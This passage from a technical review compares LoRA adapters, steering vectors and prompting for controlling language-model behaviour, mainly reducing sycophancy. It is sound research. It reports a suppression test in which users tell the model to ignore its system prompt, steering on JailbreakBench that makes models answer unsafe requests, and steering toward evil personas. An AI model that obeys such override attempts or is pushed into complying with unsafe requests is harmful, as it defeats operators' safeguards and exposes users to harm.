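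| Too few or repetitive examples | Replies reuse stock phrases, and the behaviour disappears when the wording changes | Test on conversations worded unlike the training data |
| Too many passes | Training loss falls while held-out loss rises | Score several saved checkpoints |
| Different chat template | The behaviour appears in the training program but not on the server | Compare the tokens that each program sends to the model |
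| Merging into compressed weights | The behaviour weakens after merging | Run the same prompts with the adapter merged and separate |
| Several adapters together | Each works alone but not in combination | Test the combination as if it were a new adapter |

### Learning rate

A poor learning rate can cause wide variation between seeds. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds. For one model, at learning rates fixed in advance, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning. With learning rates chosen by testing, every LoRA run came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning's median. So if scores vary widely between runs, it makes sense to adjust the learning rate before adding more seeds.

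The effect of the learning rate depends on the model and task. *PLoRA* (2025) tuned adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time and keeping the others at their best values. Accuracy varied by up to 14.2% with the learning rate, 13.1% with the rank, 11.3% with the batch size and 5.9% with α. The best settings differed between tasks and between the two models. *SparseLoRA* (2025) trained LLaMA3-8B on mathematics at six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.00095, and accuracy varied much less, staying between 78.1% and 80.2%.

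These results are compatible, because the size of the effect depends partly on which rates the researchers tried. They will find a large effect if they include a rate high enough to cause a collapse, but not otherwise. The *SparseLoRA* result does suggest that a wide range of rates works for some combinations of model and task.

Learning rates are also hard to compare without α. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) tuned rank-32 adapters on Qwen3-8B and found that the learning rate and α had the largest effects, mainly through their product. Four of its five best runs used a learning rate of 0.00005 and four used α = 8, which gives a product of 0.0004. Lee and colleagues' best run on Gemma-3-1B with a batch size of 16 used a learning rate of 0.0002 and α = 128, a product of 0.026. That product is about 64 times as large, although the learning rate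 is only four times as high.

A learning rate that is too low is harder to notice than one that is too high, because the model still writes normal text. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, plain LoRA's small initial gradients can leave it undertrained when the learning rate is low or the run is short. LoRA-GA, a variant that initialises the adapter weights differently, has initial gradients about 100 times as large, so it can still learn in some of those runs.

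### Number of examples and passes

LoRA's average scores over 11 tasks show how much Hsu and colleagues gained by using 100 training examples instead of ten:

| Model | 10 examples | 100 examples | 450 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.8 | 75.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5 | 87.2 | 82.1 |

Training used batches of ten examples and at most eight passes through the data, so the smallest dataset allowed only eight updates, while the larger ones allowed 80 and 360. Many adapters trained on ten examples were probably undertrained, despite a high learning rate of 0.003. The decline at 450 examples is harder to explain, because the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The fixed learning rate may have contributed, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss may also not always have performed the tasks best.

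Raising the rank didn't reliably help either. On Llama-3.2-1B, ranks 1, 4 and 8 averaged 62.4%, 67.9% and 63.4% over ten tasks, so rank 4 did best. On Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged 82.9%, 76.4% and 83.3%, so rank 4 did worst. A single task that succeeded at one rank and failed at another could account for most of these differences, since a 60-point change on one task moves the ten-task average by 6 points. Higher ranks also needed a lower learning rate, so this isn't a clean test of rank.

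More examples help less if they are all alike. Suppose every user in a sycophancy dataset objects with "Are you sure?" and every reply begins "I understand your concern, but". The adapter can lower the loss by learning that opening, without learning when to keep an answer. Held-out conversations from the same source won't reveal the problem, because they have the same form. *Using (Not-so) Large Language Models to Generate Simulation Models* (2025) reports overfitting in a Mistral 7B adapter even at fairly low ranks, on data similar in form to the training examples but not overlapping with them.

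The right number of training passes depends on when the behaviour appears, and the behaviour may not strengthen steadily. *Fusian* (2026) measured the strength of personality traits at different points in training. One trait, "Feeling", scored 61.2% at step 3 and 51.1% at step 6, so the first good score could be a fluctuation. The adapters reached about 96% by step 38 but took about three times as many steps, 119, to reach 100%.

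Researchers who save checkpoints during training can score the behaviour at each one and choose the earliest at which it's both strong and stable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), for example, trained adapters for ten passes and saved eight checkpoints, the earliest after half a pass.

### Chat templates

A chat model reads a conversation as one text, with special markers where each turn begins and ends. Training and serving programs can build that text differently. One program may add a default system message when the operator hasn't supplied one, leave out a line break, or use another model's markers. The adapter then receives activations unlike those it trained on. A wrong end-of-turn marker can also make the model keep generating text after its reply, because training taught it to stop with a different token.

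To find such a mismatch, a developer can print the token IDs that each program produces for the same conversation. The two lists should be identical apart from the reply. This check takes a few minutes and is worth doing before changing the training data. If the adapter must work with several templates, the training examples should include all of them.

### Merging and combining adapters

Merging an adapter into compressed weights can erase its changes by rounding, as described above. QLoRA adds a smaller problem because it trains the adapter on top of compressed weights, including their rounding errors. Merging that adapter into the original 16-bit weights avoids rounding its changes away, but those weights differ slightly from the ones it was trained on. In both cases, the developer should score the same prompts before and after merging. If the behaviour weakens, the simplest remedy is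 to keep the adapter separate and accept that the model runs more slowly.

A simple arithmetic mistake can spoil the combination of two adapters. Their combined change should be B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Adding the A matrices and the B matrices separately gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which contains two extra products, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that did not occur in training.

Even a correct sum of two adapters may not preserve both behaviours, because each was trained without the other. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, rotating a trained shift by 26° towards another trait's shift removed half of its gain for the four traits. If two shifts have the same length and are at right angles, their sum is 45° from each of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the sum is also about 1.4 times as long, but it suggests that two traits can easily interfere. Training the second adapter with the first one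 frozen, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, is safer because the second can adjust to the first.

### Is small size itself the problem?

An adapter can fail because the model lacks an ability that the behaviour needs, or because training didn't bring out an ability the model has. Smaller models often lack abilities that larger ones have, but size alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, adapted OLMo-2-7B checkpoints did no better on science questions than always giving the most common answer until pretraining had reached 105 billion tokens. Adapters on later checkpoints did better, although the model was the same size.

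The test is to prompt the original model for the behaviour. Hsu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B are one example. The LoRA adapters had rank 1, were trained on ten examples, and were tested with prompts that did not ask for the behaviour. All scores are percentages.

| Behaviour | Original, not asked | Original, asked | LoRA, not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate vocabulary | 2 | 79 | 27 |
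| Step-by-step arithmetic | 6 | 56 | 54 |
| Programs in C++ | 0 | 57 | 53 |
| Positive rewrites of negative reviews | 20 | 31 | 86 |
| First-person summaries | 7 | 9 | 36 |

The model could clearly use ornate vocabulary, so the adapter's low score is a training failure. The adapter's task was harder, though, because it had to override prompts for childlike words. More or better training examples would be the natural next step, and a larger model would be unnecessary.

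The C++ scores combine a behaviour, writing in C++, with a skill, solving the problem, and the two should be measured separately. A reply earned half marks for C++ that failed some tests and full marks for a correct program, so a score of 53% could come from a model that almost always wrote C++ but rarely solved the problem. If so, the adapter had taught the model to write in C++, and the remaining errors reflect the model's programming ability.

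However, prompting doesn't always reveal what a model can do. The model wrote few positive reviews or good summaries when asked, but did much better with an adapter. So a failed prompt is weak evidence that the model can't perform a behaviour, though a successful one is strong evidence that it can. Before giving up, a researcher should try different instructions, add a few examples to the prompt and sample many replies. If the model succeeds in 5% of attempts, 20 samples will include at least one success about 64% of the time.

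For sycophancy, the researcher first checks that the small model answers each question correctly when the user hasn't stated an opinion. A question it gets wrong can't test whether it keeps a correct answer. Next, the researcher instructs the model to keep correct answers unless the user gives a good reason to change them. If the instructed model keeps its correct answers with most mistaken users but the adapted one doesn't, the training is probably at fault. If neither can tell a good argument from a bad one, even after several attempts, a more capable model is the better choice.

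One anecdotal report from a very small model is encouraging. In a comment on the post *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a reader describes a quick replication of contrastive weight steering on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Instead of sycophancy, the reader targeted how much weight the model gave to authority in moral judgements. The two LoRAs were easy to train, and the effect grew steadily with steering strength while the text stayed coherent over a wide range. On the reader's main measure, the method scored 19.03, against 17.36 for a carefully written prompt, but eight methods that edit activations scored higher. The comparison scores seem to come from a different model, Qwen3.5-4B. The reader doesn't mention repeated seeds, so the report shows that the method can work at this size, but not how often it would.

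### A testing procedure for one adapter

Before training, the developer runs the prompt test and writes down targets. For the sycophancy adapter, the targets might be to resist at least 75% of mistaken users and accept at least 80% of good corrections. Setting them in advance prevents the developer from lowering the standard after seeing the results. The developer also needs two separate sets of conversations, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. With 200 conversations in a test, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points from sampling alone.

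Training then needs a stopping rule. For example, *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) trained safety adapters for at most ten passes over the data and checked the loss every ten updates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless held-out prompts. It stopped training after three checks without improvement and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss. For a behaviour adapter, the developer should also generate and score replies from a few of the best checkpoints.

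Once the learning rate is settled, the developer runs the same training recipe with three seeds, and with more if the results disagree. The developer also trains a control adapter, with the same settings and number of updates, on neutral data such as the same questions with the model's ordinary replies. The control is necessary because almost any training can change a behaviour. In the warmth study, for example, training models to be warm also made them more sycophantic.

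Suppose the adapters give these results, in per cent:

| Model | Resists mistaken users | Accepts good corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 85 |
| Control adapter | 38 | 84 |
| Sycophancy adapter, seed 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Sycophancy adapter, seed 2 | 84 | 83 |
| Sycophancy adapter, seed 3 | 79 | 61 |

The adapters resist mistaken users 81% of the time on average, a gain of 43 points over the control. Comparing them with the original model would overstate the gain as 51 points. The third adapter has become stubborn, which an average over the three would partly hide. The recipe is therefore not yet repeatable, although either of the other two adapters might be good enough to use. Someone releasing a single adapter can choose one of those two, but should test it again on new conversations, because the best of several runs tends to look better than it is.

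The final test should vary the format as well as the questions. Besides the repeated objections and claims of expertise discussed earlier, it should include free-text and multiple-choice answers, and prompts with and without a system message. The developer should report both the lowest score among these formats and the average. The last run should use the actual server, with the template, compression and other adapters that users will encounter.

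The search also needs a limit, such as three learning rates and two versions of the dataset. If the adapter still misses its targets but the prompted model meets them, the developer can use the prompt. If both miss them, trying another base model is a better use of the remaining effort.

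## Which method controls behaviour better, and on which inputs

Comparing methods of control requires measuring both how fully the behaviour appears on inputs like those used in training (strength) and how far it extends to out-of-distribution inputs (reach).

Suppose a model declines to agree with mistaken users 30% of the time, on both trivia and medical questions. An adapter trained on trivia raises this to 90% on trivia and 60% on medical questions. A steering vector built from the same trivia raises it to 60% on trivia and 50% on medical questions. The adapter does better on both, but only half of its gain carries over to medical questions, compared with two-thirds of the vector's. Most published comparisons measure only how strongly each method changes behaviour, not how much of the change carries over to other topics.

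### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of how strongly the methods control behaviour. It tests prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer. The model must work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its reply to an unrelated instruction.

Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that include the concept, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary replies to other instructions. The researchers computed the extracted vectors from both sets, but used only the 72 replies with the concept for LoRA and full fine-tuning. They tested each method on ten new instructions per concept. For the steering methods, they tried 14 coefficients, picked the best one on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

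An LLM judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

It is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent and relevant reply that leaves out the concept gets 0, 2 and 2, which has an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. A reply with 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. These are the average scores:

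| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
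| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Plain trained vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

A sparse autoencoder is a large dictionary of directions learned from a model's activations without labels. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it.

Prompting scored highest and fine-tuning second, with extracted vectors far behind. A reply scores between 1 and 2 if it contains the concept and is relevant and fluent, and 0 otherwise, so each method's average score limits how often it can have succeeded. The difference of means averaged 0.24 across the four columns, so at most 24% of its replies succeeded. The same calculation gives between 31% and 62% for LoRA, and between 45% and 89% for prompting.

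AxBench's ranking is more certain than some of its details. The benchmark tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts on the smaller model. LoRA scored lower on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 2-billion-parameter one, although prompting improved by about half, so the LoRA settings may not have suited the larger model. The concepts came from labels for sparse autoencoder features, and the researchers acknowledge that these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Sycophancy is a disposition, and Bas and Novak found that extracted vectors control dispositions better than they supply specific content. AxBench may therefore underestimate how well an extracted vector can control sycophancy.

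### Better training for steering vectors

A single trained vector can score much higher than the plain one in the last row of the table. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors with the same next-token loss and tested them on the same benchmark. Their vectors scored 0.663 and 0.568 on the smaller model, where the earlier ones had scored 0.072 and 0.001.

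They had searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, with 72 runs for each combination of method and loss. They also picked a random coefficient at each training step, so the vector learned to work at a range of strengths. The earlier vector was trained at one strength and then rescaled for testing, which may be why it did so badly.

Their main contribution is RePS, the preference loss described earlier. For a reply y⁺ with the concept and a reply y⁻ without it, of n⁺ and n⁻ tokens, training raises

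(β/n⁺) log p(y⁺) − (1/n⁻) log p(y⁻)

while the program adds the vector. The weight β is the difference log p(y⁻) − log p(y⁺) in the original model, or 1 if that is larger. A reply the original model finds very unlikely, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, therefore gets more weight. DPO-style losses instead compare both probabilities with the original model's, which can hold the steered model close to its usual replies. One such loss, BiPO, scored 0.199 at layer 10 of the smaller model, where RePS scored 0.756.

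The researchers trained rank-4 LoRAs with the same two losses, on four layers of each model. The last two columns below cover 100 concepts and longer replies on Gemma-3 models, so they aren't comparable with the other columns.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
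| One vector, next-token loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| One vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, next-token loss | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

When both are trained with RePS, LoRA scores higher than the steering vector on the 2-billion-parameter model. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the vector scores higher at layer 20 and the two are nearly level at layer 31. The vector scores higher on both larger models. RePS also improved LoRA in every setting, so the choice of loss matters for adapters too.

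These results suggest that a well-trained vector can match or beat an adapter that isn't at its best, but it is too early to conclude that vectors overtake adapters as models grow. LoRA again did worse on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one, and Wu and colleagues say that a more thorough search might find better settings for it. Placing adapters on only four layers also works less well than LoRA's best placement.

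### Training a vector to imitate a prompt

Prompting beat every steering method on the 9-billion-parameter model in both tables. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) therefore used prompting as the example for steering to imitate. They ran the same reply through a model twice, once with an instruction to show a trait and once without, and subtracted the activations to find what the instruction added at each token. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, this difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token.

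Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), lets the coefficient vary. It replaces the activation h with

h + α max(0, w·h + b) d

where training sets w, b and d. If w·h + b is 1.5 at one token and −0.4 at the next, the program adds 1.5αd to the first and nothing to the second. In its most successful form, PSR does this at every layer, and training minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and the prompted ones. Each token then provides thousands of numbers to match instead of a single next token to predict, which may help when there are only 72 examples per concept.

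These are AxBench scores for layer-20 concepts. The LoRA scores come from the two earlier papers.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA, next-token loss | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Fixed vector at one layer, next-token loss | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Fixed vectors at every layer, next-token loss | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Fixed vectors at every layer, matching activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |
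| PSR at every layer, matching activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |

PSR scored higher than prompting on both models, although its replies on the smaller one were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Much of the improvement doesn't depend on the variable coefficient, since fixed vectors trained to match activations at every layer scored 1.053 on the larger model. An adapter could also imitate prompted activations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

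Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three small models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. They adjusted the coefficient until the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly the traits appeared on a scale from 0 to 100. On Llama-3.2-3B, a difference-of-means vector at one layer averaged 28.9 over the three traits, compared with 91.5 for prompting, 92.5 for PSR at every layer and 95.8 for fixed vectors at every layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 34.8, 71.6, 83.9 and 83.6, in the same order. So an extracted vector can look weak on sycophancy even when a trained one matches a prompt. The experiment did not test reducing sycophancy, and its test questions came from the same generator as the training questions.

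Formatting instructions were harder. A trained vector at one layer barely affected three of four models, and PSR was sometimes better than prompting and sometimes worse. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that a single direction per instruction type can't represent. Combining prompting and steering worked best. On Gemma-2-2B, adding single-layer PSR to prompting raised the share of instructions followed from 66.8% to 83.2% but lowered coherence from 88.6 to 84.5. An operator who already has a system prompt against sycophancy could therefore keep it and test adding a vector.

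In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, a shift adapter made of trained vectors also matched LoRA on short-answer tasks.

### CLAS and LoRA with ten examples

Hsu and colleagues compared the methods using very few training replies. Their method, CLAS, keeps an extracted vector fixed and learns only its coefficient, which varies with the activation.

The 11 tasks each require a behaviour that the test prompt doesn't include as an instruction. Some prompts leave the choice open, such as a programming problem that the model should solve in C++. Others contain the opposite instruction, such as to answer a question incorrectly when the steered model should answer it correctly. CLAS, LoRA and ReFT all had rank 1 and trained on the same ten replies per task, with ten more for choosing a checkpoint. LoRA adapted the last MLP matrix in every layer. Fixed steering used the same vectors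 as CLAS, with one coefficient for all layers.

These are the average accuracies on ten of the tasks, in per cent:

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering | 52.5 | 64.0 | 74.6 |
| CLAS | 58.3 | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| LoRA | 62.4 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| ReFT | 65.1 | 76.8 | 73.7 |

The averages leave out JailbreakBench, where the aim was to make the model answer unsafe requests. LoRA scored at most 2% with every model, while CLAS scored 65–88%. The training replies contained only the opening of an answer, which may have been too little for LoRA to learn from.

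Fixed steering came last on the 1-billion-parameter Llama and on Qwen, but it did well on tasks that mainly concern tone. Averaged over four models, including a 70-billion-parameter one, it scored 86.0% on making reviews positive, compared with 87.5% for CLAS, and was slightly ahead on ornate vocabulary. On step-by-step arithmetic, it scored 42.0%, compared with 76.0% for CLAS. The arithmetic result fits the earlier evidence that constant shifts do less well on multi-step calculations.

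Another experiment shows directly the benefit of varying the coefficient. The model had to return three labelled fields: a negative version of a document, a positive version and an exact copy. CLAS learned from ten examples to steer in opposite directions in the first two fields, while preserving the format and copying the document almost perfectly. None of 40 fixed coefficients produced both versions, because a positive coefficient made everything more positive and a negative one made everything more negative. Distinguishing mistaken users from correct ones would be harder, because no label in the text marks them.

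### Is the comparison fair to LoRA?

Besides the ten replies, the steering methods used 50 to 200 labelled prompts per task, which LoRA didn't. For many tasks, half of these prompts described the behaviour in words, for instance by asking for advanced, complex vocabulary, while LoRA was trained only on examples of the behaviour.

CLAS has less to learn than a rank-1 adapter. The adapter adds b(a·x), and training has to find both what to measure, a, and what to add, b. CLAS has the same form, but the extracted vector supplies b, so training on ten replies only has to determine when to add it and how much. Learning this can help even without the extracted vector. On Qwen2.5-7B, CLAS with a random direction averaged 72.4% over all 11 tasks, compared with 65.1% for fixed steering along the extracted vector. On Llama-3.1-8B, fixed steering along the extracted vector did better, at 73.8% against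 63.1%.

The test sets are also small. With 50 prompts per task, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Averaging over ten tasks reduces the margin for the difference between two methods to about 5 points. CLAS's 7.5-point lead over LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B is larger than that margin, but LoRA's 4.1-point lead over CLAS on Llama-3.2-1B isn't.

Differences between tasks are a bigger problem, because they make the averages of little use for choosing a method for a new behaviour. On both Qwen and Llama-3.2-1B, CLAS did better on five tasks and LoRA on the other five. On Qwen, most of CLAS's lead comes from ornate vocabulary, where CLAS scored 89% and LoRA 32%. Without that task, CLAS averages 86.0% and LoRA 84.0%. On Llama-3.2-1B, LoRA's lead comes from translation into Chinese and French, where LoRA scored 57% and CLAS 8%. Without translation, CLAS is ahead by 63.9% to 63.0%.

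Prompting is again a strong baseline. Hsu and colleagues also prompted the original models for the behaviour. Averaged over the same ten tasks, prompting scores 86.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, about the same as CLAS, and 55.9% on Llama-3.2-1B, below CLAS and LoRA. Training a change may therefore be more worthwhile on a very small model, which follows instructions less reliably.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

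A direction that controls a behaviour could also help monitor it. An operator would measure how far each activation points along the direction and flag high values. Hsu and colleagues tested this by projecting the activation at the end of a prompt onto a direction, then fitting a simple classifier to that single number. Random guessing would score about 50%.

LoRA's directions are poor detectors, only slightly better than random ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA's directions averaged 70.6% across layers and tasks, compared with 66.4% for random directions and 96.1% for the extracted vectors used by CLAS. At the best layer for each task, the figures were 94.9% for LoRA's directions, 92.4% for random directions and 98.9% for the extracted vectors. Results on the other models were similar.

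The test favours the extracted vectors in two ways. First, they were extracted from labelled prompts of the same kind as those in the test, so they were already fitted to this task. Second, the test used b, the direction that LoRA adds in its update b(a·x), rather than a, the direction along which it measures its input. The test couldn't use a directly because LoRA adapted an MLP matrix, so a doesn't lie in the residual stream. The result shows that an operator can't reuse the direction an adapter adds as a monitor, but the adapter might still detect the concept internally.

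A method can also be good at detecting a concept but bad at steering with it. AxBench scores detection by how often a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 0.940 on detection but only 0.098 on steering. The difference of means scored almost the same on detection (0.942) but more than twice as high on steering (0.239). An operator who wants to both reduce and monitor sycophancy may therefore do best to use an adapter or trained vector to reduce it and a separate extracted vector to monitor it.

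### Reach: contrastive weight steering

All the results so far use new test inputs that resemble the training inputs. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* examines test inputs that differ from the training inputs. Its premise is that researchers can get good examples of a behaviour only in simple situations but want to control it in harder ones.

Its method, contrastive weight steering, uses the usual recipe of prompted answers to train one LoRA for a trait and another for its opposite, both on simple questions. The steered weights are

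W + k(B₊A₊ − B₋A₋)

where the first product comes from the adapter for the trait, the second from the adapter for its opposite, and k sets the strength.

Suppose a weight change had only two numbers, one for agreeing with users and one for writing longer replies. If training on sycophantic answers gives (3, 2) and training on blunt answers gives (−2, 2), the difference is (5, 0). Both kinds of training lengthened replies equally, so the subtraction removes that effect, though real weight changes won't cancel this exactly. Adding the difference to the model's weights with a negative multiplier k then makes the model less sycophantic without shortening its replies.

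The researchers compared weight steering with activation steering, which used persona vectors extracted from the same kind of data. On sycophancy tests that differed more from the training questions than the tests in earlier steering studies did, activation steering was surprisingly weak and weight steering did better. The advantage was clearest in the content of the answers rather than their tone. This matters because a model can stop giving compliments and still endorse a wrong answer.

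A second sycophancy test used maths problems in which the user suggests an answer. The user was always right in training and always wrong in the test, so a model could learn in training to agree whether or not the user was right. Weight steering again counteracted this better than activation steering.

The researchers steered models towards an "evil" persona and asked them multiple-choice questions about whether to act ethically. The effect of activation steering carried over less well to direct answers. When the models reasoned before answering, activation steering also made their final answers contradict their reasoning more often. The results depended surprisingly heavily on the exact question format, so testing a single format would give only weak evidence of how widely an effect generalises.

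In the last test, the researchers trained a model never to refuse school mathematics questions, then tried to make it refuse harmful questions written in the same style. They had refusal examples only for blatantly harmful requests. Weight steering worked, but activation steering with the same refusal data didn't. Mixing refusal examples into ordinary training also generalised surprisingly well, so a method doesn't always need to subtract adapters to generalise well.

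These findings are encouraging for adapters but have substantial limits. The researchers studied only one of several kinds of activation steering, persona vectors, and tested side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions. The tasks were fairly simple, and the researchers did little to optimise weight steering, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what it can do.

The comparison with persona vectors also doesn't show why weight steering reaches further. The reason may be that it changes weights, or that its changes are trained, while persona vectors are extracted. On AxBench and in Heyman and Vandeputte's persona tests, trained vectors were far stronger than extracted ones. A researcher could separate the two explanations by training constant vectors on the same contrasting answers. The weight steering paper's appendix includes a related comparison, with contrastive steering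 that changes only the biases.

The same weight differences may also be useful for monitoring. The researchers measured how closely the weight changes in models fine-tuned on various datasets pointed in the "evil" direction. With a few exceptions, this identified the models trained on data that causes emergent misalignment, without any examples of the models behaving badly. This doesn't contradict the poor detection results for LoRA's directions, because recognising a concept in a prompt is a different task.

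### Reach when the user pushes back

An input can also differ from the training data because the user is trying to get around the control. Wu and colleagues tested this by suppressing concepts instead of adding them. They scored the absence of a concept from 0 to 2 and combined this with the relevance and fluency scores as before.

On prompts that invited the concept, an instruction to avoid it worked better than a RePS vector with a negative coefficient (1.297 against 1.035 on Gemma-3-12B). In a second test, with 20 stricter rules, the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. The instruction scored 0.427 when it came before the user's message and 0.171 when it came after, while the vector scored 0.870. Larger models were easier to attack this way because they follow users' instructions more closely.

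A steering vector isn't part of the text, so a user can't argue with it. But some vectors work better than others. On Gemma-2-9B under the same attack, the RePS vector scored 0.952 at layer 20 and 0.518 at layer 31. An adapter isn't part of the text either, so it might share this advantage, but the test didn't include suppression with LoRA.

For sycophancy, the equivalent attack is the user message "Stop correcting me and just agree". This test is useful because it can show differences between methods that perform equally well on polite disagreements.

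### Why the rankings differ

The way a vector is made has the largest effect. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a difference of means scored 0.178, while three projects that each trained one fixed vector with the same next-token loss got 0.001, 0.568 and 0.504. Changing only the training recipe also raised LoRA's score at that layer from 0.641 to 0.793. A claim that either method beats the other therefore means little without the training recipe for both.

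Which method does better also depends on the amount of training data. When Hsu and colleagues increased the training set from 10 to 100 replies, CLAS rose only from 86.5% to 88.6% over all 11 tasks on Qwen2.5-7B, while LoRA gained 16 points and nearly caught up. LoRA overtook CLAS by 4.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by 7 points on Llama-3.2-1B. An extracted direction is most useful when there are too few replies to learn one. CLAS moved ahead again with 450 replies, but mainly because LoRA's scores dropped, as described earlier.

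The ranking can change again depending on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Prompting suppressed concepts better than the steering vector did until users attacked the prompt. Persona vectors did worse than contrastive weight steering on unfamiliar sycophancy tests, although both methods use much the same data. The strength rankings in AxBench and the CLAS experiments would not have shown either result.

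A fair test for the sycophancy example would train a LoRA and a set of fixed vectors, one per layer, on the same few hundred conversations, with the same number of tuning runs for each. The researcher would then scale both until the model resists the same share of mistaken users on familiar trivia, say 80%. With the two methods equally strong on trivia, any difference on medical questions, repeated objections or demands to agree would be a difference in how broadly they work. The researcher should also test both methods with users who are right, because a method that makes the model resist their corrections too works too broadly.

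## Side effects of adapters and steering vectors

An adapter that makes a model resist mistaken users and accept good corrections can still have three kinds of side effect. The first is lost ability, where the model gets worse at something it could do before, such as doing arithmetic, solving equations, writing fluently or keeping to the subject. The second is an unintended change in another behaviour. For example, the model may become curter with everyone, and training for warmth made models more sycophantic. The third is weakened safety, where the model goes along with harmful requests it used to refuse, or misbehaves in areas its training data didn't cover.

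### Comparing side effects at equal strength

Most interventions do more damage the harder they push, so a weak one can look harmless because it hardly does anything. Suppose tests of an adapter and a steering vector give these results, in per cent:

| Model | Resists mistaken users | Accepts good corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 85 |
| With the adapter | 80 | 70 |
| With the vector | 50 | 78 |
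| With the adapter scaled down | 50 | 81 |

The adapter has a smaller side effect than the vector when both produce the same level of the target behaviour. Multiplying BA by a number below 1 weakens an adapter, just as a smaller coefficient weakens a vector. When the adapter is weakened to match the vector's 50% on the target behaviour, it lowers accepted corrections by 4 points, compared with 7 for the vector. Without this scaling, the adapter lowers them by 15 points, but it also changes the target behaviour much more than the vector does.

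The side effects of two methods can be compared directly when the methods are about equally strong. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. As in AxBench, a judge scored the replies from 0 to 2 for containing a given concept, for relevance and for fluency. On the smaller model, LoRA raised the concept score by 1.08. FLAS, which uses a shared network to generate the change to the activations from a description of the concept, raised it by 1.06. LoRA reduced relevance less for almost the same gain, lowering it by 0.30 compared with 0.67 for FLAS.

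On the larger model, a steering method did better than LoRA. PSR, which imitates a prompt, raised the concept score by 1.41 and lowered relevance by 0.20 when applied at every layer. LoRA lowered relevance about as much, by 0.19, but raised the concept score by only 0.82. However, the LoRA in this study had rank 4, changed only the attention output matrix in four layers, and was tested at a single strength. A better-placed adapter might have done better on both models.

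### Steering compared with prompting

Yang and colleagues also combined eleven measures of side effects into one number. The measures cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. They divided the loss on each measure by the width of its scale, then averaged the results. A drop of 0.4 in relevance, on a scale from 0 to 2, counts as 0.20, and a drop in mathematics from 60% to 55% counts as 0.05.

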